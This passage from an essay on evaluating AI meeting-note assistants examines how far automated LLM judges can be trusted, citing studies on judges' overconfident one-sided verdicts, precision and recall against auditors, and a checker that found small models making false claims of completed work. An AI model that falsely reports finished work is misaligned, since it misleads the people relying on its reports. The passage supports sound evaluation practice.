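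The checklist method averaged 74.9 per cent accuracy on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 70.1 per cent when the same model gave a direct verdict. These figures give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The results cover faithfulness as a whole, so they don't show how well the certainty questions work by themselves.

### Checking automated judges

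A large test needs automated judges, but these judges have some of the same faults as the assistants they grade. Xu asked language models to check claims against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or insufficient. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, chose "supported" or "refuted" in 21 to 48 per cent of cases. On 35 claims labelled "insufficient", they did so in 9 to 29 per cent.

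The instructions for those results strongly encouraged the verdict "conflicting" and gave three examples of it. When the instructions only named the four verdicts, the judges took a side on 59 to 64 per cent of the conflicting claims. They had often detected the conflict. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45.

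Xu studied fact-checking, and nobody has independently confirmed that all the "conflicting" labels are right, so the rates may not apply to meeting notes. If judges behave the same way there, they will approve notes that treat Ben's remark as settled and mark down notes that call it unsettled. A test that relied on them would push assistants towards reporting false commitments.

The usual safeguards, voting and filtering by confidence, help only partly. Xu had three older models vote on each claim, and in 13 of the 27 wrong verdicts examined, one model had not taken a side and the other two outvoted it. Treating a claim as conflicting whenever any model labelled it that way cut wrong one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7 to 10.0 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on clear claims from 78 to 67 per cent. Filtering by confidence worked poorly because the models' average confidence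 was 0.90 when they wrongly took a side and 0.93 when they were right to take one.

A tester also can't easily recover a judge's doubt from the probabilities it assigns to words. In one of Xu's runs, a judge gave its verdict after explaining its reasoning, and it assigned that verdict a probability of almost exactly 1 every time. A tester should explicitly ask the judge for a spread of readings and check it against people's labels.

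High overall accuracy can also hide poor judgement of commitments. Wu and colleagues compared their judge of Airbnb support notes with an expert auditor on 522 cases. The judge was 96.5 per cent accurate on whether a note had captured the agent's commitments, with a precision of 0.389 and a recall of 0.583. These figures are consistent only if precision and recall refer to the rare notes that failed. On that reading, the auditor agreed with about 39 per cent of the failures the judge flagged, and the judge caught about 58 per cent of the real failures. A judge that approved every note would have been about 97 per cent accurate. Human annotators, voting in threes, had lower precision and recall than the judge, at 0.333 each.

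A judge's reliability can also vary by question. In the group-chat study, the judge agreed closely with a human annotator on whether an agent had asked if a promise still stood (kappa 0.94), but less closely on whether an agent dropping a promise had told the person it was owed to and explained why (0.64).

Testers can use such checks to correct their results. If a judge as accurate as the one at Airbnb flagged 40 notes in 1,000, about 16 of the flags would be right. Since the judge finds only 58 per cent of failures, about 27 notes would actually contain failures. This assumes that the judge performs equally well on the new notes, which is less likely if failures are much more common or much less common in them than in the notes used to check the judge.

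Tang and colleagues were more cautious about their checker's results. It flagged a bad promise or a false claim of completed work in 45.9 per cent of replies from four small models without tools. People confirmed only 69 per cent of a sample of the flagged failures, so the researchers also reported a lower bound of 31.5 per cent. For meeting notes, people should review some of the entries the judge approved as well as those it flagged, because any failures it missed will be among the approved entries.
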